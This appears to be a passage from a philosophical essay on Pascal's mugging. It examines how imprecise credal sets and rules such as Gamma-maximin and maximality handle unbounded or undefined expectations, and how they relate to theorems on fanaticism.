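To help Pascal, a credal set must contain a probability function that violates one of de Blanc's assumptions. That function could give some computable worlds a probability of zero. Or it could give them all positive probabilities that fall so fast that no positive computable function stays below them. A steep enough stakes penalty makes them fall this fast.

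### Finite expectations without a common limit

Jeffrey's objection suggests a credal set in which all the expected utilities are finite. Suppose Pascal is sure that a stranger will run the St Petersburg game honestly and that the stranger's resources limit it to some number of tosses, but he has no idea what the number is. For each k, his set contains a function P_k that assigns probability 1 to the limit being k tosses. The game's expected utility under P_k is k happy days, which is finite for every k but has no upper limit across the set.

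Under Gamma-maximin, Pascal pays at most one day, the game's value under P_1. Maximality and E-admissibility let him refuse at any price of a day or more, but they also let him accept at any finite price, whereas in the standard mugging they forbade paying more than bU. For example, if the stranger asks for a million days, the game is worth at least that much under P_k for every k of a million or more. Under minimax regret he must accept at any finite price, because the regret from refusing has no upper limit. Optimism-pessimism also requires this if he gives the best case any weight.

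If the stranger threatens to take 2^n days instead of giving them, Gamma-maximin is the rule that fails. Under P_k, the expected loss from refusing is k days, and k has no upper limit, so Pascal would give up any finite number of days to avoid the game. Lowering every function's credence in the stranger's honesty to 10^-16 divides all the expected gains and losses by 10^16, but they still have no upper limit.

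Some theories don't allow a set like this one. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011), for example, assumes that a credal set is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its own limits and all mixtures of its members. As k grows, the chances of the prizes under P_k approach those of the uncapped game. Closing the set therefore adds a function under which the game has infinite expected utility.

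### Finite under some functions and infinite under others

An agent's set might contain just two credence functions. Both assign probability 10^-16 to the mugger being honest, but one assigns probability 1 to his stopping at 100 tosses and the other assigns probability 1 to his not stopping. Handing over the wallet has an expected value of 10^-14 − 1 happy days under the first function and an infinite expected value under the second.

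Gamma-maximin requires Pascal to refuse. Maximality and E-admissibility permit him to refuse or to pay any finite price, since an infinite expected payoff exceeds any such price.

If Pascal mixes the two functions, any weight he gives the uncapped game, however small, makes paying infinitely good. So if his set is convex, the function that is certain of the cap is the only one under which he should refuse, and without it all the rules would require him to pay. Hájek's sceptical agnostic was in the same position with the wager, because his permission not to wager depended on the single function that gave God's existence a probability of zero.

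### A range that comes close to zero

For Rinard's agnostic, whose credence is greater than 0 and less than 1/100, a very large prize and an infinite prize have opposite effects. The table assumes that paying means giving up one happy day.

| Prize | Refusing is better when p is below | Expected utility of paying across the range | Maximality | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^-3 | from −1 to 9 | Either | Refuse |
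| 10^18 | 10^-18 | from −1 to about 10^16 | Either | Refuse |
| 10^100 | 10^-100 | from −1 to about 10^98 | Either | Refuse |
| Infinite, or an uncapped St Petersburg game | no value | ∞ throughout | Pay | Pay |

In the first three rows, the expected utility of paying gets arbitrarily close to −1 without reaching it. As before, some function permits refusal for each finite prize, but which function does so depends on the prize. If the prize is infinite, paying has infinite expected utility on every function, so none permits refusal. The greatest lower bound on the expected utility of paying therefore jumps from −1 to infinity.

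The mugger doesn't need to offer an infinite prize, because every possible prize in the uncapped game is finite. If he caps the game at 1,000 tosses, the agnostic may refuse, because the game is worth only 1,000p days and some of her credence functions have a p below 1/1000. If he removes the cap, she must pay. But the cap matters only if the coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, which has a probability below 10^-301. It is hard to accept a theory that makes her whole choice depend on that event, although the problem comes at least partly from assuming that an unbounded utility can be averaged.

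Including zero in the range does not change the lowest expected utility of paying for a finite prize, which is −1. It does matter for an infinite prize, because only the function with p = 0 still gives paying an expected utility of −1. The regularity principle forbids that function, so it takes away little of her protection against a single finite promise but all of her protection against an infinite one.

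Hájek and Jackson mention that a range can respect regularity if its lower end is infinitesimal, that is, positive but smaller than every positive real number. An infinitesimal credence multiplied by any finite prize is less than the price of the wallet, so the agnostic could refuse all finite promises because one function in the set favors refusing. But evidence of any finite strength would leave that credence infinitesimal, so belief inertia returns. For an infinite prize, the answer depends on how the chosen number system multiplies infinities by infinitesimals. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* considers one system in which the product is undefined, so wagering has no expected utility.

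### When losses have no limit either

Unbounded losses can leave Gamma-maximin unable to rank two acts even when every expected utility is finite. Suppose Pascal's set contains a function Q_k for each whole number k, and under Q_k he can expect to lose k days to some being from the Seventh Dimension whatever he does. The mugger offers nothing in return for the wallet. Under Q_k, refusing is worth −k and paying is worth −k − 1, so refusing is better by a day under every function.

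But the lowest expected utility is minus infinity for both acts, so Gamma-maximin ranks them equally. It therefore doesn't recommend that Pascal keep his wallet over paying for nothing, or that he buy bread over burning his money. A limited gain or loss leaves the lowest expected utility at minus infinity.

Maximality and E-admissibility still require him to refuse, because they compare the acts under one probability function at a time, and under each function the expected loss of k days is the same for both acts. But if the losses depend on what he does, and for every k some functions make paying worse by k days while others make refusing worse by k days, then both acts are permissible however much the mugger charges.

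### Expectations that don't exist

With unlimited gains and unlimited losses in one gamble, even a single probability function may give no answer. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced the Pasadena game to show this. A fair coin is again tossed until it lands heads, on toss n. If n is odd the player receives 2^n/n, and if n is even the player pays 2^n/n. The first five payoffs are 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and 32/5. Multiplied by their probabilities and added in that order, the payoffs give

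1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

which converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If one takes two losses after each gain, the same terms become 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, and the sum is half as large, about 0.35. Other orders give any total one likes, including plus or minus infinity. The game doesn't depend on the order in which anyone lists its outcomes, so it has no expected utility.

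Suppose the mugger offers Pascal the Pasadena game in exchange for his wallet, with payoffs in days of happy life. One credence function in Pascal's set assigns probability 1 to the offer being a lie, so under that function paying has an expected utility of −1. The others assign some positive probability, however small, to the offer being genuine, and under them the expected utility of paying is undefined.

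Earlier sections stated maximality in two ways, which agree when all expected utilities exist but disagree here, where the expected utility of paying is undefined under at least one credence function. One version permits paying only if it is at least as good as refusing under some function. No function meets that condition, so this version forbids paying. The other forbids paying only if refusing is better under every function. Refusing isn't better where the expected utility of paying is undefined, so this version permits paying. With two options, E-admissibility has the same ambiguity.

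| Treatment of functions with no expected utility | One function certain that the offer is a lie | No such function |
|---|---|---|
| They can't support an act | Must refuse | Neither act permitted |
| They prevent any act from being ruled out | Either | Either |
| Pascal ignores them | Must refuse | No functions left to consult |

Hájek and Jackson remark, in discussing the wager, that an inequality fails when one of its sides is undefined. They are right, but this doesn't settle whether the failure should count against paying or against the case for refusing. Gamma-maximin needs a rule for this case too, because a minimum is undefined when some of the values it ranges over don't exist.

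### Hájek and Smithson's argument

Hájek and Smithson (2012) use the Pasadena game to argue that rational people may need indeterminate probabilities. Epistemic rationality requires an open mind about contingent matters that the evidence hasn't settled, such as whether one will get to play the game. Practical rationality requires being able to act decisively at least sometimes. If a person has any exact positive credence that she will play, some of her options have no expected utility, so decision theory can't advise her. If her credence is exactly zero, decision theory can advise her, but she no longer has an open mind. Hájek and Smithson propose a credence whose upper probability is positive, which keeps her mind open, and whose lower probability is zero, which lets her decide.

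This argument for imprecision is unusual because it relies on choices being impossible without imprecision, rather than on thin evidence. But Hájek and Smithson's solution needs a function that assigns exactly zero, and a lower probability of zero isn't enough. The range of Rinard's agnostic also has a lower probability of zero, yet under each function in a range like hers, the expected utility of paying for the Pasadena game is still undefined. The person is therefore no better off than someone with an exact credence of one half.

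It also depends on how the other functions affect her choice. If they prevent any act from being ruled out, she may pay any price for the Pasadena game, which leaves her with little guidance. If they can't support an act, or if she ignores them, she treats the mugger exactly as a closed-minded person would. Her open-mindedness still affects other choices, such as whether to buy a ticket that pays out if the mugger is one day shown to be honest. But as with the sceptical agnostic, no evidence can raise a credence of zero.

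### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to admit only probability functions that give every act a finite expected utility, with limits on these values that hold across the whole set. This removes all the difficulties above. De Blanc lists a smaller set of hypotheses among the ways out of his theorem. He also suggests an uncomputable utility function and gives an example of an unbounded one with finite expected utilities, but he regards a bounded utility function as perhaps the simplest remedy. However, restricting the credal set this way means that Pascal rejects probability functions because of the size of the payoffs. Two people with the same evidence about the Seventh Dimension would have to hold different opinions if one of them valued happy days without limit and the other didn't.

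One could instead restrict the theory to bounded gambles, whose payoffs have a finite minimum and maximum. Walley's theory does this, and Troffaes follows Walley in interpreting the lower expected utility of a gamble as the highest price an agent would pay for it. The restriction excludes the St Petersburg and Pasadena games, but not the mugger's promise of 10^18 days or any other finite number. It therefore doesn't affect the original mugging, and it gives no advice about games with uncapped payoffs.

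*Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (2013) extends the theory of coherent prices to unbounded gambles, including ones with infinite prices. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), an agent who values a gamble at infinity is willing to buy it at every finite price, but no finite price is fair for both buying and selling. This attitude is coherent, but an agent who values the mugger's offer this way would give up everything he has for it.

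For games like Pasadena, Kenny Easwaran proposed using a "weak expectation". If someone plays the game many times, the average payoff is very likely to be close to 0.69, so he would value a single play at that amount. Functions in Pascal's set that gave no expected value would then give one, and paying for the Pasadena game would be worth 0.69p − 1, which is negative at every p. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that the proposal depends on neglecting outcomes with tiny probabilities. The repeated game looks infinitely good if one neglects the improbable large losses, and infinitely bad if one neglects the improbable large gains. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that weak expectations can be a very poor measure of a single play. The weak expectation equals the ordinary one whenever the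 ordinary one exists, so it makes no difference to the mugger's finite promises.

Another repair compares two acts by the expected difference between them, taken state by state, instead of by their separate totals. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game on every outcome, so it is obviously better. But neither game has an expected utility, and Sprenger and Heesen report Terrence Fine's finding that the usual axioms allow an agent to prefer Pasadena. The expected difference is 1, so this method ranks Altadena higher. Hájek and Nover (2006), in *Perplexing expectations*, suggest that adding axioms might settle how to value such games. Comparing differences also repairs Gamma-maximin in the example with the functions Q_k, where refusing is better by exactly one day throughout. However, scoring acts against the status quo left Pascal vulnerable to the pickpocket.

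The method depends on which outcomes of the two acts occur together. If two St Petersburg games use the same coin tosses, the expected difference between them is zero. If they use separate coins, the expected difference is undefined, although the games offer the same prizes at the same chances. It is still undefined even if every prize in one game is a day longer.

Comparing differences doesn't avoid de Blanc's theorem either. The environments in his 2009 proof produce their huge utilities whatever the agent does, so they would cancel when we compare paying with refusing. But we can change the construction so that half of the environments give the huge utility only if Pascal pays and half only if he refuses. These environments are also computable, and the same proof applies to each half. After weighting by probability, infinitely many hypotheses then favour paying by at least one happy day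 each, and infinitely many favour refusing by at least one happy day each. The expected difference is therefore undefined under every function that satisfies his assumptions.

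## Do imprecise rules escape the theorems on fanaticism?

Imprecise rules escape the theorems only for claims whose lower probability is zero or shrinks as the prize grows. When the probability is a known chance, such as the odds of a fair lottery, an imprecise agent with unbounded utility is as fanatical as a precise one and will give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize.

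The theorems derive fanaticism from principles that look much weaker than expected utility theory, and most of the theorems don't require the agent to be able to rank every pair of options. So an agent may not avoid fanaticism just by having no single probability to multiply by a payoff.

### The devil's fifty thousand trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps the ticket would give 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below 10^-21, so its holder almost certainly dies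 that night.

Beckstead and Thomas use this story to show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects is timid, reckless or non-transitive. On a timid theory, sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. On a reckless theory, any sure payoff is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite one. Recklessness is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

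The proof follows the devil's trades. If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always offer another swap that is an improvement, and a finite number of slight drops takes the probability from 1 down to any positive number. If betterness is transitive, the last ticket is then better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Timidity is hard to accept even when the payoff is unlikely from the start. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone redesigns it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives, except that one time in a hundred it fails and saves only 999. That seems clearly better. The raffle is then changed 999 more times. Each change multiplies the larger payoff by ten and saves one fewer life if the ticket fails, while the chance of failure stays the same. The raffle now gives a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and a winning ticket that fails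 saves nobody. Each change was an improvement, yet on some timid theories the final raffle is no better than the original one.

An imprecise agent can't avoid the trilemma by leaving some pairs of tickets unranked. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if the smaller payoff at the higher probability is "no worse" than any larger payoff at the lower one. A theory on which the two tickets can't be compared is therefore timid.

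### Wilkinson's arguments from scale, remote events and learning

Wilkinson uses a moral case. A donor with $2,000 can buy bed nets that will certainly save one life, or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Fanaticism, together with stochastic dominance, favours the research. (Stochastic dominance is the principle that a prospect is better if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability for some level.)

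One of Wilkinson's arguments relies on the principle that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same number. Suppose that fanaticism is false because no prize at some tiny probability ε is better than a sure good v. If some smaller sure good is worse than a large enough prize at ε, then scaling up both until the smaller good equals v reverses the ranking, which violates the principle. Otherwise, even the most trifling sure good beats any prize at ε. Then there must be two probabilities between ε and 1, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trifle at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

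His other arguments concern events that the agent can't affect. The simplest principle is background independence, which holds that adding the same known, distant outcome to both options should not change their ranking. If this principle is false, someone may need to study ancient Egypt to decide what to do today. But even people who accept background independence face a similar problem if they reject fanaticism, because their uncertainty about remote events can change the ranking.

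Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a version of this argument that needs no advanced mathematics. Here it is with a 10 per cent chance instead of a tiny one. A person can create one happy life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of creating eleven. Nobody knows how many happy lives there are on a distant planet. This table pairs the possible numbers with the outcomes of the gamble, and ten of its columns have a probability of 9 per cent each.

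| Probability | 10% | 9% | 9% | … | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 10 |
| The sure life, plus the planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 11 |
| The gamble, plus the planet | 11 | 1 | 2 | … | 10 |

Each total from 2 to 10 has a 9 per cent chance under both options. The sure life has a 10 per cent chance of a total of 1 and a 9 per cent chance of 11, while the gamble has a 9 per cent chance of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of 11. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the sure life. If the planet shouldn't affect the choice, the gamble must also be better without it. The construction never multiplies a payoff by a probability, and it also works at a probability of 10^-16, with more columns and a prize of just over 10^16 lives.

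In Wilkinson's own version, the remote uncertainty is independent of the gamble, but it has to be spread very widely. If the sure good is one happy day and the gamble has a 10^-16 chance of paying off, a spread of about 10^16 days is enough. He then imagines that the uncertainty concerns the ancient Indus Valley and that years of excavation would remove it. Someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts background independence must judge the gamble better than the sure good before digging, even though she knows that she will judge it no better whatever the excavation reveals. Wilkinson thinks this is deeply irrational and that accepting fanaticism avoids it.

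### The same principles against fanaticism

In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) finds that the principles behind these arguments can't be trusted in general. One is separability, the principle that uncertain events far away don't affect which option is better here. Russell adapts a result by Seidenfeld and colleagues to show that separability contradicts stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters.

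The proof uses St Petersburg games. Let W be a game that creates 2^n happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss n, and let X and Y be games with the same chances but one life fewer in each outcome. By stochastic dominance, W is better than either X or Y. By separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin can link the outcomes of X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap places. Each game keeps its original chances, but X and Y together now create exactly twice as many lives as W, whatever happens. So the two pairs are equally good, which contradicts the claim that the pair of W games is better.

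The argument for fanaticism needs separability only for prospects with finitely many outcomes, and that restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance. Russell doubts that any reason to believe the restricted principle isn't also a reason to believe the general one. Kosonen suggests restricting separability instead to remote events that are probabilistically independent of the choice. This version also supports fanaticism, and it avoids the contradiction because X and Y depend on the same coins as W.

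Wilkinson's argument from learning has a worse problem. It relies on what Russell calls negative reflection: if X is not better than Y given any possible answer to a question, then X is not better than Y now. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. A fanatic might choose between two independent St Petersburg games with payoffs in lives, one of which creates one more life in every outcome. The improved game is better by stochastic dominance. But once it has been played, it has produced some finite number of lives, and a fanatic prefers the unplayed game to any finite number. So he knows that, whatever the result, he will no longer think the improved game better, and negative reflection then implies that it is not better now. Kosonen turns this into a money pump. The fanatic will pay $100 to exchange the result for the other game,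 and because he foresees this, he will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange.

The premises of the argument from learning therefore can't all be true. If one replaces negative reflection with a weaker principle that covers only finitely many possible answers, fanaticism follows again, for gains, for losses or for both. Russell doesn't say whether fanaticism is true, but concludes that every consistent view is very strange.

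### The premises that need a complete ranking

Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma and the table with the distant planet need only a transitive ranking, which may have gaps. So they also apply to an agent who follows maximality and often can't say which of two acts is better.

Two of the other premises do rule out gaps, and one of them is negative reflection. In Russell's example, someone can't rank a three-day hike against a one-person show. Plan X gives her the hike if a coin lands heads and the show if it lands tails. Plan X′ gives her the show on heads and the hike on tails, so the two plans are equally good. Adding a free sticker to the hike in plan X makes that plan better than X′ by stochastic dominance. But given heads, she is comparing a hike and a sticker with a show, and given tails, a show with a hike. She can't rank either pair, so by negative reflection the improved plan isn't better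 than X′ after all.

(Stochastic dominance itself needs care when outcomes have gaps in their ranking. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, gives counterexamples to the usual formulation for incommensurable and infinite values. Pascal's outcomes in the finite muggings are numbers of happy days, which are all comparable, so his gaps come only from his probabilities.)

The other such premise, simple comparability, says that a fair coin toss between a good outcome and a bad one is good, bad or neutral overall. Russell's version of the argument with finitely many answers requires it. He notes that Tarsney has defended a theory that rejects simple comparability and makes stochastic dominance the only requirement of rational choice under risk. On that theory, taking a fanatical gamble and declining it are often incomparable, much as paying and refusing are for an imprecise agent.

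The imprecise rules don't let Pascal escape the theorems this way. If a fair coin decides whether he gains 1,000 happy days or loses 10, every probability function in his set gives that prospect an expected value of 495 days. His credal set produces gaps only when its members disagree about probabilities, and they agree about a fair coin.

### From a lottery ticket to the mugger

The theorems take probabilities as given. Wilkinson describes each lottery by a single probability measure, although he says in a note that much of his discussion carries over to imprecise probabilities. Pascal's credal set makes no difference to a lottery with known chances, since all its members agree on those chances. If he can trade one happy day for a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 happy days, all three rules require him to do so, even if he finds that absurd.

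In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that anti-fanaticism, the view that one should decline such gambles, is untenable in full generality. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of the paper, someone who holds this view can make a series of choices that leaves him with a prospect he thinks worse than his first. A Pascal with imprecise credences avoids this only because he buys the lottery ticket, and so isn't generally anti-fanatical.

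His willingness to buy lottery tickets also limits how far he can resist the mugger. Suppose his lower probability for the mugger's honesty is 10^-20, and the mugger promises 10^21 happy days. Suppose also that a fair lottery with 10^20 tickets offers the same prize at the same price. Buying a ticket is better than keeping the wallet. On every function in the set, the mugger is at least as likely to deliver as the ticket is to win, so paying him is at least as good as buying the ticket. So if betterness is transitive, paying the mugger is better than keeping the wallet.

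For someone who follows expected utility on each function, this is the condition aU > c again. But the argument also applies to anyone who is fanatical about known chances and accepts that a prize is no less worth having when its probability is uncertain but at least 10^-20. Such an agent must pay for a large enough promise. He can't reply that he has no exact credence, because the argument never uses one.

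If the lower probability is zero, no lottery ticket can link the wallet to the mugger's offer. However many tickets the lottery has, some function in the set makes the mugger less likely to deliver than the ticket is to win, even if the range only comes arbitrarily close to zero without including it. The devil's swaps can't provide the link either, because each one leaves Pascal with a positive known chance. They can take him down to a chance of 10^-1000, but no finite number of slight drops takes a lower probability from 1 to zero. Pascal can therefore be reckless about lotteries, refuse every finite promise from the mugger and still have transitive preferences.

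The argument with the distant planet fails at the same point. If the mugger promises n + 1 lives, the gamble dominates on probability functions that give his honesty a probability above 1/(n + 1), and the sure life dominates on functions that give it less. The mugger can make n large enough for the gamble to dominate on every function if the lower probability of his honesty is 10^-20, but not if it is zero.

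A lower probability that falls in proportion to 1/U has the same effect, because the comparison lottery needs more tickets each time the prize grows, and the ticket never becomes worth its price. Both escapes have drawbacks, because no evidence can raise a lower probability of zero, and a penalty on large stakes needs some justification independent of the mugging case.

These rules also have a sensitivity like the one Wilkinson finds absurd. If Pascal's range starts at 10^-1000, a promise of 10^1001 days obliges him to pay, and if it starts at zero, no finite promise does. Wilkinson says that a change from zero to a positive probability is a difference in kind, and so is less troubling than a jump between two positive probabilities. That is a fair point about lotteries, where people can count the tickets, but it helps less with Pascal's range, because nobody could tell from a conversation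 in an alley whether its lower end is 10^-1000 or zero.

### A ruined planet in another galaxy

Some imprecise rules pass the test of remote events and others fail it. Suppose Pascal counts everyone's happy days, not just his own. The mugger promises the standard 10^18 days, then mentions that his people, if they exist, long ago ruined a planet in another galaxy, destroying 10^18 happy days. Nothing Pascal does can help that planet.

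| Total value in happy days | Mugger truthful | Mugger lying | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, no ruined planet | 10^18 − 1 | −1 | −0.99 |
| Refuse, no ruined planet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, ruined planet | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Refuse, ruined planet | −10^18 | 0 | −100 |

Under Gamma-maximin, Pascal pays if he has heard about the planet and refuses otherwise. The arithmetic is the same as for the levy in the alley, but the loss now happened long ago in another galaxy. A belief about a distant planet can also stop him from paying. If the mugger threatens to take away 10^18 days, Pascal would normally pay. But if he believes that the mugger's people, should they exist, once gave a distant planet 10^18 happy days, he ignores the threat, because the lowest expected value of paying is −0.99 and that of refusing is zero.

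This is the kind of dependence that Wilkinson's objection from ancient Egypt was meant to exclude, and it arises with only two possible states. Gamma-maximin therefore violates even the restricted form of separability for prospects with finitely many outcomes. But a remote event whose value is known doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to every expected value. Neither does an uncertain event that has nothing to do with the mugger, provided that Pascal's probabilities for it can vary independently of his probabilities for the mugger's honesty. The lowest expected value of the event is then added to the lowest expected value of each act. Pascal can therefore ignore ancient Egypt, but he has to consider the history of the Seventh Dimension because it bears on whether the mugger is honest.

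A defender of Gamma-maximin could say that the ruined planet is relevant because paying is a hedge that makes a gain probable in exactly the case where there is already a loss. The same reasoning is behind the rule's treatment of Ellsberg's urns. It is harder to accept here, because the days Pascal would gain do nothing for the people who lost theirs, and paying can't change whether the loss happened.

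What happened in the other galaxy makes no difference under maximality or E-admissibility, just as the levy made none. Under both rules, Pascal may either pay or refuse at the standard stakes. An agent who satisfies separability in this way is fanatical about known chances, as the theorems would lead one to expect.

Russell's contradiction arises again for games with infinite expected utility. If Pascal compares the St Petersburg games W and X by expected utility, both have infinite value under every probability function in his set, so he can't say that W is better, although it gives an extra life in every outcome. He then keeps separability but violates stochastic dominance. A precise agent must also choose between the two principles.

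### Learning the exact probability

Now suppose there is an exact probability that the mugger is truthful, and Pascal expects to learn it before he decides. Given the standard promise, he will pay if the probability is above 10^-18 and refuse if it is below. Because the probability could turn out to be above or below 10^-18, this plan doesn't conflict with what any of the rules recommends now.

This is true more generally. If paying is no better than refusing at any exact probability in the range, it is no better on average under any function that mixes those probabilities, and its lowest expected value is no higher. So if Pascal knows he won't favour paying at any exact probability, none of the rules can favour paying now. Learning the exact probability for free can't make him worse off under any function, because he can then choose the better act. But under Gamma-maximin he won't give up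 even a hundredth of a happy day to learn it. In the worst case the probability is 10^-20, so he keeps his wallet, as he would have done anyway, and has lost that hundredth of a day.

Rinard's agnostic faces a problem if she might learn the exact probability. Her range includes every probability between 0 and 1/100 but not zero itself, so at present no finite promise can oblige her to pay. But any exact probability she learns will be positive, and she knows in advance that the mugger could then name a prize large enough to oblige her.

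The mugger can make an offer without waiting for the answer: "Whatever the exact probability p turns out to be, I'll give you 2/p happy days." If each function in her set is certain of one value of p, paying has a net expected value of p × 2/p − 1 = 1 day under every function, so all three rules require her to pay. The prize is finite for each p but has no upper limit across her range, so the offer works much like an uncapped St Petersburg game. An agent whose range includes zero can still refuse, because under the function with p = 0 the mugger delivers nothing.

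The agnostic might answer that there is no exact probability to learn. On Levi's view of imprecision, the range doesn't represent ignorance about some hidden number, so "whatever the exact probability turns out to be" refers to nothing. That reply is reasonable about the Seventh Dimension, but not about a machine whose chance of paying out is fixed and unknown.

Other kinds of information cause trouble even when the range is well above zero. Pascal's earlier plan under Gamma-maximin, to pay if a coin landed heads, has the same structure as Wilkinson's excavation. He abandoned the plan once he saw heads, and if the coin had landed tails, planning to pay and planning to refuse would have had the same result. So Gamma-maximin violates negative reflection even when the question has only two answers. It also violates the sure-thing principle, a weaker principle that Russell tries in place of negative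 reflection. The sure-thing principle says that if two options are equally good unless some event happens, one should rank them as one would if it did happen.

Maximality satisfies the sure-thing principle, provided that every function gives the event a positive probability, but it also violates negative reflection. Suppose one plan has Pascal pay the mugger if a coin lands heads and refuse if it lands tails, with a bonus of 0.02 happy days on heads. The other plan has him refuse on heads and pay on tails. The plan with the bonus is better by 0.01 days under every function. Once the coin has landed, he is comparing paying with refusing, and a bonus of 0.02 days is far too small to decide between them, so he can no longer say that the plan with the bonus was better.

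This seems a milder fault than Gamma-maximin's. Pascal never comes to think that the other plan was better, so he no longer has a reason to pay to avoid seeing the coin. And because of the St Petersburg games, anyone who accepts both fanaticism about known chances and stochastic dominance has to give up negative reflection anyway, so Wilkinson's objection from learning can't favour a precise fanatic over an imprecise one.

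### Snow in Los Angeles

Another argument for imprecision is that it might explain why people refuse a mugger but accept some other long shots. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* describes two cases. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for the agent's pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children promises to release it, for the same pocket change, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would walk away from the mugger and pay the warlord, and thinks many people would do the same. He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, so expected value theory treats them alike. A rule that ignores all small enough probabilities can't distinguish them by probability alone either.

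Imprecise credences can escape the theorems on fanaticism. Suppose weather records put the chance of snow between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, two million children are at risk, and the agent's probability for the spell lies between 10^-20 and 10^-10. Wilkinson cites GiveWell's 2019 estimate that preventing a young child's death costs about $3,710, so five dollars could otherwise save about 0.0013 lives.

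| | Lives at stake | Probability | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 2 × 10^6 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 20 to 200 |
| Mugger | 10^15 | 10^-20 to 10^-10 | 0.00001 to 100,000 |

All three rules require the agent to pay the warlord, because even the lowest expectation is far above 0.0013 lives. In Mugger the expectation ranges from well below that figure to far above it, so maximality permits refusal and Gamma-maximin requires it. The verdicts differ because there are weather records for Los Angeles but none for spells. As with the two coins, a precise agent can say that further evidence would change her credence in snow less than her credence in the spell, but if the two credences are equal, expected utility gives them equal weight.

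Kaczmarek himself explains the difference by how much a possibility would force someone to revise her picture of the world. Ten heads in a row is improbable but would call for no revision, whereas interdimensional magic would overturn everything she believes about the laws of nature. He first proposes that she may ignore a possibility if its distance from her picture of the world, averaged across the theories she takes seriously, is too great. He rejects this proposal with an example in which three events are possible and the average distances of two are just above the cutoff. She may then treat the third as certain, although the only theory that supports it has a probability of 2 per cent. He therefore adds a condition about credence. An outcome is outlandish, and she may ignore it, if it occurs only in models of the world that she scarcely believes and that together receive a tiny share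 of her credence.

The two explanations have different implications when the mugger raises his offer. In the example with ranges, the agent must pay once the mugger promises to save more than about 1.3 × 10^17 people, because the lower probability is positive. Kaczmarek's principle lets her refuse however many people he promises to save, since a larger promise doesn't make magic less outlandish. The principle therefore gives the protection people wanted from ranges, at least against muggers who rely on fantastic claims.

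Ranges do better when a claim is ordinary but has no evidence behind it. Suppose a stranger writes that he has inherited a fortune and will vaccinate a million children if the agent sends him five dollars. Nothing in the story conflicts with the laws of nature, so Kaczmarek's principle doesn't let her ignore it. If she gives his claim a probability between 10^-12 and 10^-4, the expected number of lives saved runs from a millionth to 100, and maximality permits her to delete the message. Kaczmarek recognises a similar difficulty in Moonshot, where the warlord might dump the medicine in the sea even if it snows.

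The support that the pair of cases gives to either explanation depends on people's reactions to them, and Kaczmarek's evidence of those reactions is informal. He reports that a few people he spoke to thought it permissible to turn down both offers, though they found it more counterintuitive that anyone should have to pay the mugger. Wilkinson gives reasons to distrust such reactions in general. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million, and people were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. Some of the reluctance to pay a mugger may come from the same neglect of small probabilities, which credal sets don't justify. But this neglect can't explain all of the reluctance if the same people would pay the warlord at long odds.

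Wilkinson's example of a donor shows how much the defence depends on the lowest probability function in the set. The evidence that positronium research would succeed is thin, so she may reasonably have a range of probabilities for it, but success would bring infinitely many happy lives. If every function gives the research some positive chance, all three rules require her to fund it rather than buy bed nets that would save one person from dying of malaria. She is free to buy the nets only if some function gives her $2,000 no chance of making the difference to the research.

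## How does imprecision compare with bounded utility and with ignoring small probabilities?

Bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities can both protect Pascal against promises and threats of any size, provided his credence in the mugger is low enough. Imprecise credences can't do this by themselves if their lower bound is above zero. But the first two approaches also make him turn down a fair lottery ticket that he would buy if his credences were merely imprecise, and each has other serious problems.

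### A ceiling on utility

Utility is bounded if it has a finite maximum and minimum, however good or bad the outcome. Write B for the ceiling on gains, measured in happy days at their present value. A promise that comes true with probability p then adds at most pB to the expected utility of paying, so no promise can succeed if

p < c/B

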